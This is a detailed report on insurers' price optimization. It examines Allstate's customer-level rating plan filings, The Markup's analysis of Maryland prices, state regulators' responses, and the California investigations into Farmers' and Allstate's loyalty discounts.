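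Two states were considering further steps in late 2026. California surveyed insurers on how they deploy and govern AI and what role vendors play, with answers due on December 30 (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). The department will use the answers to decide whether it needs new safeguards. Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized AI actions. This could stop a system that departs from its instructions, but it might not stop an optimizer that raises loyal customers' prices, because the insurer may have authorized those increases.

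## Customer-level prices: Allstate's rating plan in Maryland and other states

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the US, asked Maryland to approve a new rating plan. The state's reviewers wanted more detail, and in 2014 Allstate gave them three prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current price, the price that a new cost model indicated, and the price Allstate proposed to charge. Insurers usually keep such data secret, but these figures ended up in a public database, so outsiders could study how an insurer treated individual customers as well as the relativities in its plan.

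### How Complementary Group Rating works

Allstate called the plan Complementary Group Rating. It let the company use a new cost model without rebuilding its existing rating plan. A better cost model usually has different variables from the old one, and rebuilding a rating plan around it is expensive and unsettles customers. In Colorado, Allstate's existing plan had 43 multiplicative steps and the new cost model had 114. Allstate kept the old plan and multiplied its result by one extra factor for each policy. If the old plan gives $800 and the new model gives $1,000, a factor of 1.25 reproduces the new price, and any factor between 1.00 and 1.25 gives a price between the two.

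Allstate's systems could not link a factor to a policy number, so the company assigned factors to what it called micro-segments. Each micro-segment was a combination of the customer's territory, the birthdate and gender of the oldest driver, and the number of years with a previous insurer. Nearly every customer had a micro-segment to themselves. Allstate gave each micro-segment a factor from a list of 1,000 values, half a percent apart, that ran from 0.1066 to 9.3823. The factors it proposed to use in Louisiana ran only from 0.7759 to 1.4668, though critics cited the extremes of the full list.

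In a letter to Colorado's regulator, Allstate (2016) said it chose the factors to maximize the "overall estimated retention of the book", which meant the number of vehicles it expected still to insure at the end of the policy period. The choice was subject to three constraints. Each price had to lie between the current price and the indicated one, each change had to stay within a set range (20 percent either way in Colorado), and the overall rate level could not change.

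Allstate estimated retention with two models, one predicting whether a customer would accept a renewal offer and the other whether the customer would leave during the policy period. Allstate's *Loss Model Variable List*, part of the Maryland filing, lists the inputs to both. The renewal model used the customer's age, insurance score, number of past renewals, current premium, expected change in premium and three previous premium changes. Someone who has stayed through three increases has shown some tolerance for them, so these inputs contain information about how the customer reacts to price.

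### The Wisconsin filing

The plan became controversial in December 2014, when the Consumer Federation of America publicized a Wisconsin filing with 1,300 pages of tables that sorted customers into about 100,000 micro-segments. The federation's *Smoking Gun Reveals Allstate's Illegal Auto Insurance Pricing Scheme* (2014) gave the example of a man in Mequon with a perfect driving record and more than five years with his previous insurer. If he was born on January 12, 1968, he paid 29.5 percent more than "the exact same driver" born on April 9.

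The birthdate was only part of a label for telling policies apart, so the gap between the two factors doesn't have to come from a three-month age difference, which couldn't change anyone's accident risk that much. Allstate later told Colorado that its choice of the four characteristics was "somewhat arbitrary" and that it could have used other details instead. The two birthdates probably belonged to two existing customers, whose cars, households and claims could differ in ways that the new cost model reflected. The criticism is fairer for a new applicant who happened to share all four characteristics with an existing customer, because the applicant would receive the factor calculated for that customer.

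The more serious finding was that the filing referred to "marketplace considerations" without explaining them. According to the news organization The Markup, Allstate's lawyer dismissed the federation's letter as "flawed speculation" and said the plan applied "uniform, mathematical rigor" to a practice that had been ad hoc.

States learned different amounts about those considerations, depending on what they asked. In September 2014, Michigan's regulator asked whether Allstate was using price optimization, and in particular whether the plan raised prices for existing customers to attract new ones. Allstate (2014) replied that the factor depended on expected losses and on "policyholder disruption", but did not mention a retention model. It also assured Michigan that it would always charge two identical risks the same premium.

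Five months later, Allstate gave Louisiana a more qualified answer. Allstate (2015) wrote that identical risks in different micro-segments could receive different factors, but that it ran a check to make sure their premiums came out equal. It defined identical risks as those that match on every characteristic in both the old plan and the new cost model. Allstate had never found such a pair in any state where it ran the check, so the check had not yet protected anyone.

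### Maryland's refusal and the 2020 analysis

In January 2014, Allstate told Maryland's reviewers that the proposed prices came from an "iterative process" whose constraints reflected policyholder disruption and business considerations. The state rejected the plan that May, five months before it declared price optimization illegal. Geoffrey Cabin, the regulator who wrote the rejection letter, objected to unequal results rather than to Allstate's aim. He wrote that Allstate was "failing to limit rate increases in a manner that treats all insureds" with similar risk characteristics equally.

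The public record labels the filing "withdrawn". A spokesman for Maryland's regulator told The Markup that Allstate withdrew it only after the state had emailed the denial, and that he could not explain the label. In February 2015 Allstate told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the plan, and listed Maryland among the states where it had withdrawn the filing.

The Markup and Consumer Reports (2020) found the customer data while going through hundreds of Allstate's filings, and no other filing they saw had enough detail for the same analysis. They removed 70 policies that they could not match with census data, which left 92,722. The Markup began with a regression:

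proposed price = −$34.51 + 0.94 × current price + 0.12 × indicated price

An extra dollar in the current price adds 94 cents to the proposed price, and an extra dollar in the indicated price adds only 12 cents. So the plan would have kept most customers' premiums close to what they already paid. The equation accounts for 99.4 percent of the variation in proposed prices, but almost any plan that changes most premiums by less than 5 percent would fit about as well. The equation's errors were more useful because they revealed a separate group of customers with much larger increases.

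| Proposed change | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a decrease of up to 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% |

To find out what separated the groups, the journalists fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Its inputs were the current premium, the gap between the current and indicated premiums, the customer's age, gender and years with a previous insurer, and two facts about the zip code. They built the tree on 80 percent of the policies and tested it on the other 18,544, of which it put 99.69 percent in the right group.

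That figure is less impressive than it looks because Allstate's rules required every price to move toward its indicated value, which made the direction of each change known in advance. Guessing "small" for every increase would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The tree's results for large increases are a better measure. It correctly identified 356 of the 366 in the test data, with only seven false alarms.

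The customers with large increases were already paying a lot. Their indicated increases were at least $381, and the lowest current premium among them was $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median of $860.49 for all customers. The Markup illustrated the effect with two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County.

| | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Current premium | $2,617.42 | $814.48 |
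| Increase needed to reach indicated premium | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Proposed increase | 20.0% ($522.45) | 4.8% ($39.17) |
| Proposed premium | $3,139.87 | $853.65 |

The boundary was not exact, because another 200 customers met both dollar conditions but would have received increases of only about 5 percent. One seems to have been a 42-year-old woman in Baltimore County who paid $1,885.32, just above the threshold. Her premium needed to rise by about $1,167 but would have risen by $86. Another woman of the same age in the same county paid $3,610.58 and needed almost the same dollar increase, and her premium would have risen by $706.

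Allstate did not dispute any specific part of the statistics. A spokeswoman called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because the plan "was never used", and said the proposal was meant to minimize disruption and provide competitive prices. She was right that no Maryland customer paid these prices, so the data show only what Allstate intended to charge. That matters less for an investigation of the company's aims than for a claim of damages.

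### What the Maryland prices prove

The Markup called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders, but the two men's cases only weakly support that description. Their indicated premiums were about $3,185 and $992, so they did not cost the same to insure. Neither would have overpaid by Allstate's own estimate. The man facing the 20 percent increase would still have paid slightly less than his indicated price, and the other would have paid 14 percent less than his. The plan treated them unequally in how quickly each would have lost his discount.

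The customers who had been overpaying have a stronger complaint. Half of the 48,700 in the first group were paying at least $150.04 more than their indicated premium, and the median discount was $1.92. One man paid $6,149.75 when his indicated premium was $1,795.52, and Allstate proposed to cut his premium by $5.83. Even with the full half percent discount at every six-month renewal, his premium would have taken about 123 years to fall to the indicated level. The NAIC understood that customers under an ordinary cap usually reach their indicated premium within three renewals.

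But these tiny discounts reveal little about customer inertia. If the retention model had determined them, some customers who were likely to leave should have received larger ones. Nobody in Maryland got a discount of more than half a percent, which is one step in Allstate's list of factors. A uniform ceiling looks like a constraint that someone set by hand. Allstate may have set it because people who have overpaid for years seldom leave, but the prices can't show that.

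The dollar threshold is harder to interpret. Consumer Reports inferred that Allstate expected customers with cheap policies to shop around and those with expensive policies to stay. This is possible, since current premium was an input to both retention models. But the same pattern could arise even if all customers were equally sensitive to a percentage increase. Suppose each 1 percent increase lowers anyone's chance of renewing by half a percentage point. Collecting another $100 from the man who pays $2,617.42 takes a 3.8 percent increase, which lowers his chance of renewing by 1.9 points. Collecting it from the other man takes a 12.3 percent increase, which lowers his chance by 6.1 points. An insurer that wants to raise a given sum while losing as few customers as possible will therefore start with the largest premiums.

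A hand-set rule could also explain the threshold. Allstate might have capped increases at 5 percent for most policies and at 20 percent for those above a certain premium, perhaps because it thought large policies were furthest out of line with cost. The absence of increases between about 5 and 9.5 percent fits such a rule. The 200 exceptions fit it less well, unless it had further conditions. The data can't settle the matter because they contain no predicted renewal rates. They also omit the number of drivers on each policy, which the retention models used.

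Louisiana's filing provides a useful comparison, because Allstate gave that state a table of indicated and proposed increases. These are some of its rows:

| Indicated increase | Proposed 0–5% | Proposed 5–10% | Proposed 10–15% | Proposed 15–20% | Proposed over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25% | 8,383 | 563 | 103 | 1,879 | 2 |
| 30–35% | 4,726 | 391 | 57 | 1,214 | 5 |
| 50–75% | 3,368 | 498 | 98 | 1,498 | 10 |

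Of the roughly 44,500 customers who needed increases of more than 20 percent, 72 percent would have received less than 5 percent, 20 percent would have received between 15 and 20 percent, and fewer than 8 percent would have fallen in between. A rule based only on the percentage increase each customer needed would have put nearly everyone in a row into the same column. An optimizer often produces this kind of split by pushing prices to their limits, as with customers A and B earlier. The table doesn't rule out a hand-set dollar threshold here either, but it shows that the split was not unique to Maryland.

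The Markup also found that men, customers aged 41 to 62 and people in zip codes that were at least 75 percent nonwhite would have received a disproportionate share of the large increases. It linked the age pattern to the high premiums that customers in that age group already paid, and the patterns for men and nonwhite zip codes may have a similar explanation. These findings are evidence of whom the plan would have affected, which would be useful to a regulator concerned with outcomes, but they don't show that Allstate was targeting any of these groups.

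### Retention as a "tie breaker"

Bass (2017), an actuary who had reviewed the plan, gave its fullest public defense in *How to Evaluate a Rating Plan Innovation*. Bass explained that the plan solved the reversal problem, a flaw in ordinary capping. When an insurer moves each relativity only part of the way to its indicated value, the combined changes can move a customer's premium in the wrong direction.

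In one of Bass's examples, a truck driver with one past claim pays $280.09 and has an indicated premium of $303.51, an increase of 8.4 percent. The relativity for trucks should rise from 1.10 to 1.30, but the insurer limits it to 1.12. Meanwhile the base rate falls from $231.48 to $224.02 and the territory relativity from 1.00 to 0.99. The new premium is:

$224.02 × 0.99 × 1.10 × 1.12 = $273.23

The truck driver gets a 2.4 percent decrease instead of an increase, one of six such reversals among the 27 customers in the example. Complementary Group Rating multiplies the driver's premium by 1.04, which turns the decrease into a 1.5 percent increase, and it also removes the other five reversals.

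Bass argued that the plan was therefore cost-based. It moved every premium toward its indicated value and left the overall rate level unchanged. Many sets of factors could do this, so Allstate picked the one with the highest expected retention for its customers as a whole. Retention was "simply the 'tie breaker'" and not the main purpose. Bass added that Allstate was not using the plan to maximize profit or find the highest premium each customer would accept. Lynch, who also reviewed the plan at Allstate's request, suggested that it might not be price optimization.

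J. Robert Hunter (2016), in *CFA's Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle*, pointed out that Bass had done the analysis for Allstate. He also argued that reversals were rare and would not occur if insurers did not cap increases. That is true, but without a cap one driver in Bass's example would face a 31.8 percent increase. Reversals are a real defect, and a factor for each policy is a sensible way to fix them.

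The defense is weaker on retention. Calling retention a tie breaker correctly describes its place in the procedure, since Allstate applied the cost limits first, but understates how much it determines. A tie breaker normally settles a few close cases. Here, a customer who needs a 20 percent increase has about 37 permitted factors, and Allstate had 112,721 policyholders in its main Colorado company. Even with the overall rate level fixed, the number of acceptable combinations is enormous, and retention determines which one customers pay.

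Bass's table of illustrative figures includes two customers who could be the subject of a complaint. Both currently pay $416.67 and have an indicated premium of $464.70, but one drives a van and has no claims, while the other drives a car and has two or more. Complementary Group Rating raises the van driver's premium by 4.3 percent and the car driver's by 1.5 percent, a difference of about $12. Ordinary capping would have produced a gap of about $25, and Bass did not attribute the remaining gap to retention.

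Allstate admitted to Louisiana that retention could have this effect. The state's reviewer had asked about two similar risks that differed only in their shopping behavior. Allstate answered with a hypothetical pair of customers who differed only in territory, almost exactly like the two towns. If both needed increases, it wrote, "the less elastic customer may be selected to increase by more". It maintained that this was acceptable because both prices would stay between the current and indicated ones. This answer is stronger evidence than anything in the Maryland prices because it describes how the selection worked, while the prices show only the results.

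Allstate also argued that keeping more customers lowers costs for everyone. In its example, expenses are 15 percent of premium for new customers and 5 percent for renewing ones. If the renewing share rises from 90 to 92 percent, average expenses fall from 6.0 to 5.8 percent of premium. That saves only $2 on a $1,000 premium, and it does not justify charging the less price-sensitive customer more. Allstate acknowledged that it included the same fixed expense in both customers' indicated premiums.

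Revenue neutrality protects customers only as a group, and by The Markup's figures, the Maryland proposal was not neutral. The 1,831 large increases would have brought in at least $328,000 every six months, while all the discounts came to about $120,000. Allstate may have been seeking a separate increase in its overall rates, which the law allows if costs support it.

Allstate showed Colorado that average prices were moving closer to the indicated, cost-based prices. But it wrote that there was "no mechanism in this process" to force any customer's price to reach that level, and some customers with large indicated changes received no change.

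A later filing in Ohio suggests that the plan could achieve its lawful aims without a retention model. Allstate's *Complementary Group Rating*, an attachment to a filing that took effect in April 2018, replaced the model with a formula. A customer due an increase would get the first 1 percent plus 8 percent of the remainder, up to a maximum of 5 percent. A customer due a decrease would get a decrease of up to 1 percent. These rules prevented reversals, limited disruption and kept the overall rate level unchanged. Both of the 32-year-old men in Maryland would have received an increase of about 2.7 percent under these rules.

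The comparison is close to rerunning the optimizer without the suspect input, though in a different state and with a newer cost model. Ohio's discounts were nearly as small as Maryland's, which indicates that a retention model isn't needed to explain small discounts. However, the comparison also indicates that the formula would have treated the two men alike.

Removing the model didn't equalize prices for new and existing customers. Allstate gave a factor of 0.8277 to any micro-segment without an existing customer, so most new customers would have received it. About 86 percent of existing customers had factors of at least 0.9, so before fixed fees they paid at least 8 percent more than a new customer with the same characteristics in the underlying plan. The attachment gives no cost basis for 0.8277. Michigan had asked about this possibility four years earlier.

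### How other states decided

By March 2016, according to the Colorado letter, 19 states had accepted the plan without changes and seven had asked for revisions. Four, including Maryland and Colorado, were still discussing it. Allstate had withdrawn it in seven others and had not filed it in the rest. Some revisions required Allstate to move every customer at least a minimum distance toward the indicated price, while others removed the retention models or limited them to variables related to losses, expenses or premium changes.

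Florida objected to Allstate's filing in July 2014, almost a year before its commissioner's memorandum on price optimization. The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Notice of Intent to Disapprove* (2014) listed six deficiencies. The regulator considered it unfairly discriminatory to base a person's premium on a "modeled reaction to rate changes" and the company's desire to maximize retention. It reached this conclusion from Allstate's description of its method and did not need to analyze customers' prices. It also found the proposed rates too low overall, because Allstate had requested no increase when its own analysis supported one of 18.2 percent. Allstate then withdrew the filing.

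Rhode Island raised concerns similar to Florida's and also let Allstate withdraw. In Louisiana, the insurance department's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, told The Markup that the individual variables had troubled him less than the way Allstate used them. "If they were not likely to leave the company, they wanted to charge more," he said. His department did not allow it. Piazza said that insurers "just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions". His department asked unusually good ones, about retention as an objective, its link to cost, and customers with different elasticities.

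Georgia's 2019 decision concerned the plan's successor, Table Assignment Number (TAN) Group Rating, which had the same basic structure and still used a retention model to choose prices between the current and indicated ones. Allstate's *GA DOI Filing Disapproval Response* (2019) stated that no existing customer's premium would rise by more than 5 percent and that 98 percent of new customers would pay less.

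Allstate denied that the successor was price optimization, arguing that every variable in it was legal and that no customer's rate would rise unless losses supported the increase. It quoted a Missouri bulletin's example of price optimization, in which an insurer uses a person's response to earlier increases to judge how much more that person will tolerate. The Maryland version, which used three past premium changes, came close to this example. For Georgia, Allstate considered only the current premium, the premium change and components of variables already in its rating plan. Georgia still rejected the filing as unfairly discriminatory.

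In 2011 Allstate told investors that it called its more sophisticated pricing "price optimization", and in 2013 its chief executive, Thomas Wilson, credited price optimization with helping to retain customers. These statements also covered underwriting and discounts, so they don't prove what Complementary Group Rating maximized. At an investor conference in March 2015, after states had begun banning the practice, an Allstate vice president said he did not know "if it necessarily applies to Allstate".

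In 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports found retention models in Allstate's plans in ten states: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Only Arkansas explained why it allowed them. A spokesman said the state's law prohibits discrimination based on characteristics such as race, creed and national origin, so the models would not be illegal there.

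Some states may not have known what was in the plans they accepted. New Mexico approved Allstate's filing without review, as it normally does. Nevada and West Virginia said they knew of no retention model in their plans, but Allstate insisted that both plans had one. Maryland regulators approved a different Allstate filing, from 2016, after significant changes, according to *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*, a public records request (Sankin, 2019).

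Some of the states that Allstate listed in 2016 as having approved its rating plan without changes, including Texas and West Virginia, have since acted against price optimization. Michigan's new statute applies only to adjustments that are "not actuarially justified", and Allstate has always argued that any price between two sound cost estimates is justified. If Allstate still uses a retention model in Michigan, that argument could be an early test of the law.

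It is unclear whether Allstate still uses retention models anywhere. The Oklahoma Insurance Department's *PPA Jan 2026 Aug 2026 SERFF State Rate Change Report* (2026) lists a filing by Allstate Fire and Casualty, effective for renewals from June 15, 2026, with an overall effect of 0.000 percent. The list would show the same figure for a new set of individual factors that changed thousands of customers' premiums but left the total unchanged, and for a rule change that affected nobody's price. An investigator would need the filing's exhibits to tell the two apart, and Allstate has kept some such exhibits confidential in other states.

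## Internal documents and testimony: Farmers and Allstate in California

In 2015, car insurance customers in California sued Farmers and Allstate, alleging that both charged people more if they were unlikely to switch insurers. The lawsuits led the state's insurance commissioner to open an inquiry into each company, and investigators obtained internal emails, memos and presentations. In such documents, managers may discuss reasons for a price that the insurer would leave out of its filings with the regulator. Both insurers settled days before an administrative law judge was due to hear the evidence, so nobody has ruled on what it proves.

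### Why California is a hard test

In Maryland, Allstate proposed a separate factor for almost every policy, which California's rules don't allow. Under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, car insurers must base premiums mainly on driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. They may add another characteristic only if it has a substantial relationship to the risk of loss and the commissioner has adopted it by regulation. There are sixteen of these optional factors, according to *Pre-Filed Direct Testimony of Allan I. Schwartz*. Schwartz is an actuary who testified against Farmers and Allstate for Consumer Watchdog, whose founder, Harvey Rosenfield, wrote Proposition 103.

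A customer's predicted chance of renewing is not an approved factor, and Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update* argues that it never could be, because it has nothing to do with the risk of loss. An insurer that optimizes prices in California must therefore do so through the relativities of permitted factors, so a reviewer who checks the list of factors in its plan will find only lawful ones.

Persistency, one of the optional factors, is well suited to this. It measures how long a customer has been with the insurer. Schwartz cites an actuarial paper that examined 25 books of business and found that in every one, new customers had higher claims relative to premiums than existing customers and renewed less often. Persistency therefore predicts both low cost and reluctance to leave. To judge a tenure discount like the one in the earlier example, an outsider needs to know how costs change with tenure,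 which Farmers had calculated.

### From class actions to public inquiries

*Harris v. Farmers* began in the Los Angeles Superior Court and *Stevenson v. Allstate* in federal court. At Farmers' request, the Superior Court paused its case and referred the matter to the insurance commissioner under the doctrine of primary jurisdiction, which lets a court wait for the views of an agency with special expertise. The federal court did the same with the Allstate case in March 2016.

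The California Department of Insurance first questioned both insurers in writing. It found Farmers' answers insufficient to decide the matter, according to a news report that Consumer Watchdog reposted. Its exchange with Allstate stalled in September 2016 when, by Allstate's account, the company asked what procedure would follow if the department found no price optimization. The commissioner then ordered a public hearing for each insurer, in April 2017 for Farmers and in April 2018 for Allstate. In both orders, the commissioner asked whether the insurer had used illegal price optimization, how it had done so in its rates or class plan (the filing that sets out its rating factors and relativities), and how this had affected policyholders.

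Ordering a hearing let the investigators use discovery to demand records and question employees under oath. Farmers produced more than 70,000 documents, according to *Declaration of Harvey Rosenfield in Support of Consumer Watchdog's Request for Compensation*. The department, the customers' lawyers and Consumer Watchdog shared the work of reviewing them. Schwartz guided Consumer Watchdog's searches, and the results helped the lawyers choose which seven employees to question in the summer of 2018.

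This kind of evidence is expensive to gather. For the Farmers case, Consumer Watchdog asked for about $1.2 million in fees and expenses, including $213,325 for Schwartz's time. A state analyst with 30 days to review a filing could not do a similar investigation.

### Farmers' discount for long-standing customers

Farmers filed the class plan in August 2008 and was still using it ten years later. Farmers gave its largest persistency discount to customers of nine or more years, who paid about 20 percent of its premiums. Schwartz compared the relativities Farmers had calculated for this group with the ones it had selected.

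| Coverage | Indicated relativity | Selected relativity | Selected above indicated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury and property damage | 0.94 | 0.98 | 4.3% |
| Uninsured motorists | 0.90 | 0.98 | 8.9% |
| Medical payments | 0.87 | 0.98 | 12.6% |
| Comprehensive | 0.91 | 0.98 | 7.7% |
| Collision | 0.89 | 0.98 | 10.1% |

For collision cover, Farmers' own analysis supported a discount of 11 percent, but these customers got 2 percent. Farmers selected the same relativity for every coverage, even though the indicated relativities differed. This alone suggests that it did not base its selection on the cost of each coverage, though a preference for a simple discount could also explain the choice.

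Schwartz used Farmers' own figures and did not dispute how the company had calculated the indications, which avoided an argument about credibility weights. Morgan Bugbee had also testified that California's regulations require insurers to use the indicated costs.

The table gives the relativity as 0.98, but a Farmers worksheet that Schwartz includes gives 0.97, and a 2018 internal email implies the same figure by putting the discount at 3 percent for all coverages. The testimony does not explain the discrepancy. Insurers sometimes rescale a whole set of relativities, which may account for it. If 0.97 is the right figure to compare, the excess runs from 3.2 to 11.5 percent.

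Schwartz made a rough estimate of the cost to customers. In 2015, Farmers and an affiliate, Mid-Century, collected about $1.1 billion for liability cover and $810 million for physical damage cover. Schwartz took 20 percent of each figure and applied excesses of 5 and 9 percent:

$1,100 million × 0.20 × 0.05 = $11 million

$810 million × 0.20 × 0.09 = $15 million

The total is $26 million a year, or $29 million with slightly higher excesses. Both figures are a little too high, because Schwartz applied the percentages to premiums that already included the excess. If a price is 5 percent above the indicated price, the excess is only 4.8 percent of what the customer pays. Correcting for this gives about $24 million to $27 million.

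If Farmers held its overall rate level fixed, it passed this money on to newer customers as lower premiums, saving them less than 2 percent on average. That fits Schwartz's theory that long-standing customers subsidized new ones. The amounts don't show that Farmers chose this subsidy because long-standing customers would stay anyway. Schwartz relied on the internal documents for evidence of that motive.

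### What the Farmers documents prove

The most explicit document is an undated memo about a pricing project called Multidimensional Auto Pricing. It describes choosing factors with retention in mind, so that existing customers could keep subsidizing new ones. New business would lose money for its first three years, but the memo calls this a "desired subsidy", because a retention model predicted that long-standing customers would stay. Cutting prices for people likely to renew anyway would gain nothing and would make new customers' prices less competitive.

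The memo describes price optimization about as clearly as an insurer could, but its connection to California is weaker. It predates a 2007 rate revision, and therefore Farmers' filing of the 2008 class plan, and according to it, California would not fully use the factors. The memo is consistent with what Farmers later did there, as Schwartz argues, but it doesn't prove that the people who chose 0.98 were following it.

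Other documents help to fill this gap. In May 2007, a Farmers presentation on "Retention-Elasticity Modeling" ranked eleven variables by how well they explained retention, and the length of time a customer had held the policy came first. The title suggests that Farmers was also studying sensitivity to price. In April 2008, four months before the filing, Bill Martin, a senior vice president, circulated an article on price optimization and recommended being willing to "surgically allow for subsidies". In another email, Martin urged product managers to encourage subsidies that produced profitable growth, and to make intensive use of even preliminary tools for "rate optimization or elasticity". The testimony dates this email to September 2017, but the correct year is probably 2007, because the subject line is "2008 Plan Analysis" and Schwartz cites the email to show what Farmers knew before the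 filing.

A January 2017 email from Chris Maydak to Bugbee concerns the persistency decision more directly. Discussing the indications for policyholder tenure, Maydak called a tenure subsidy a "necessary evil" and warned that if Farmers followed the loss indications, it would "end up lowering rates for those who tend to renew anyway". The email can't show what Farmers was thinking in 2008, but it gives customers' expected behavior as a reason for not following the cost analysis. This is close to an example of what California's 2015 notice forbids, which is taking into account some customers' greater willingness to pay. Maydak was also writing almost two years after the notice, while the *Harris* lawsuit was pending.

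A draft presentation from June 2018 stated that the indications supported a deeper persistency discount, but that this would require a larger offsetting increase for new customers. Farmers then held a conference call with its state executive directors, who oversaw its agents in California. The revised presentation recommended leaving the discounts at their current levels, "after review" with the directors. Nobody recorded what the directors had said. On June 26, the day after Farmers employees had spent hours answering the investigators' questions in Los Angeles, Maydak wrote in an email that the plan had been not to change the discount, because changing it would make Farmers less competitive for new business.

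The June documents show concern about competition for new customers but contain nothing about whether existing customers would tolerate higher prices. Schwartz suggested that this concern might itself violate Proposition 103, which bars the commissioner from considering "the degree of competition" when judging whether a rate is excessive. Schwartz offered no legal opinion, however, on whether the ban also limits the reasons an insurer may act on. The case for a forbidden aim depends on reading the June decision together with the January 2017 email and the older memo.

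The 2018 decision to leave the discount alone would also have passed the NAIC's range test, since the current value is one end of the range from current to indicated. A reviewer with only the filing would have seen an unchanged discount and had little reason for suspicion. Only the internal documents show the motive. Whether the original 2008 selection would have passed is unknown, because Schwartz doesn't give the relativity that came before it. If that relativity was 0.98 or higher, Farmers stayed within the range, but if it was 0.95, for example, Farmers moved away from its own indication.

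### Allstate's discounts

Investigators alleged that Allstate had used two discounts in a similar way. The Distinguished Driver Discount was for customers with clean driving records, and the Multiple Policy Discount was for customers who also insured their homes with Allstate. According to *Case Update*, Schwartz concluded that Allstate had given both groups smaller discounts than its cost analysis supported because it knew they were unlikely to leave. Edward Cimini, a senior actuary at the Department of Insurance, reached the same conclusion about drivers with more than 39 years of experience, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. Driving experience is one of the three factors that California insurers must use.

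Allstate's opponents alleged that it had not only failed to increase the discounts but had, in some cases, selected a relativity above both the current value and the indicated one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group's current relativity is 0.85 and new claims data indicate 0.80. Keeping 0.85 would give the group a smaller discount than the analysis supports, as Farmers did in 2018. Choosing 0.88 would cut the discount even though the data support a larger one. If the allegation is right, Allstate's selections fail the range test, and the company can't explain them as caution about limited data, because caution wouldn't move a relativity away from the indicated value.

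Schwartz estimated the total overcharge from 2012 to 2021 at about $1.03 billion, or roughly $110 million a year, which is more than four times the annual estimate for Farmers. The published accounts give this total but not the relativities behind it, so it is harder to check than the Farmers figure.

Allstate denied the allegations. A spokesperson told The Markup that the company had never used price optimization in California, because it did not consider whether a customer or class was willing to pay more than others. The company also cited two state rules that can move a relativity away from a simple cost estimate. Insurers must calculate their factors in a prescribed sequence, starting with driving record, so each later factor can explain only the cost differences that earlier ones have not. They must also give the three mandatory factors the most weight, so an insurer whose optional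 factors have too much influence has to move those factors' relativities toward 1.00. That might reduce a 20 percent discount to 10 percent, even if the insurer never considered which customers were likely to leave.

This defense is plausible for the Multiple Policy Discount but less so for driving experience, because the weighting rule exists partly to protect the influence of mandatory factors such as experience, though experience must still count for less than driving record and mileage. An investigator could test the defense by checking whether surcharges shrank along with discounts. Weighting should move both toward 1.00, so a relativity of 1.20 should fall and one of 0.80 should rise. If only loyal customers' discounts shrank, the rule would not explain the change. The defense would also fail if the indicated relativities already reflected the sequence and the weights.

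The parties also disagreed about what counted as price optimization. In *Respondents' Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance*, Birrane and O'Day complained on Allstate's behalf that its opponents were widening the definition in the 2015 notice. When the department demanded documents in September 2018, it defined the practice to include any method that considered how likely customers were to buy, renew or switch. Andrea Stevenson, the customer who had sued, defined it more broadly, to include the use of any characteristic unrelated to risk. Under either definition, a memo showing that Allstate had consulted predicted renewal rates would nearly prove price optimization. Under the notice, investigators would also have to link those predictions to customers' willingness to pay more. Allstate's denial to The Markup closely follows the notice's wording, so it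 could be true even if the company had looked at renewal rates when it chose its discounts.

### One actuary, two reviews

Schwartz had examined Allstate's plan once before. When Allstate filed it in September 2011, Consumer Watchdog challenged it as excessive and hired Schwartz's firm. Birrane and O'Day point out that Schwartz spent more than 100 hours on the review and received additional material from Allstate over several months, including information about changes to the rating factors. In July 2012, Allstate, Consumer Watchdog and the department signed an agreement settling all their disputes about the filing, and the department approved a revised version. Nine years later, with Allstate's internal documents available, Schwartz testified that the same plan had overcharged customers from the start.

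Allstate took this as evidence that the plan was sound, since an expert on Proposition 103 had studied it at length and the expert's client had accepted it. Price optimization was also already known in 2011, as the investigators implied when they asked for documents going back to 2006. But the first review was mainly about whether the rates were too high, and it took place more than two years before California issued its notice. The filing may also have contained nothing that revealed the aim. If so, an ordinary rate review can miss such an aim even when a skilled actuary spends more than 100 hours on it.

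Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations, because the most important evidence is secret. According to Consumer Watchdog, the public version of Cimini's testimony omits the reasons for concluding that Allstate engaged in price optimization. The Markup reports that Cimini reviewed internal documents and employees' testimony, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence included anything like Maydak's email.

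Farmers' emails are public and fairly damaging, although its 2018 decision to keep a discount unchanged would look innocent in a filing. Allstate's alleged selections are more suspicious in themselves, but the documents that might explain them are still largely hidden from the public.

### The filed-rate defense

Both insurers argued that the state had already approved their prices. The filed-rate doctrine, a version of this argument, limits lawsuits over rates that a company has filed with its regulator. The argument also has a practical basis in California, where insurers must charge only the approved rate. Rex Frazier, president of an industry group, told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that the state should not tell insurers how to operate and then seek "retroactive liability years later for operating as approved".

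Farmers relied on *MacKay v. Superior Court*, a 2010 California appeals court decision. According to Rosenfield, the court held that customers cannot bring a class action over rates the commissioner has approved. Rosenfield considers the decision wrong, because Proposition 103 gives consumers a right to sue and other appeals courts have upheld that right. In 2008, for example, the court in *Fogel v. Farmers Group* declined to treat the filed-rate doctrine as analogous to Proposition 103.

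Farmers then tried to use the defense against the regulator as well as customers. It claimed a "filed rate investigative immunity", which would have stopped the department from investigating a rate it had already reviewed. Under this argument, the department could ask whether it had approved the 2008 filing and whether Farmers had charged what the filing set out, but not why Farmers had chosen its relativities. The administrative law judge and the Superior Court both rejected the argument. In May 2019, Farmers was still asking a court to halt the inquiry, according to Consumer Watchdog (2019).

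Rosenfield was an opponent asking for fees when he gave this account, but the rulings matter for detection. If approval prevented later investigation, an insurer that left its aim out of a filing would be safe once a reviewer approved the filing without noticing that aim.

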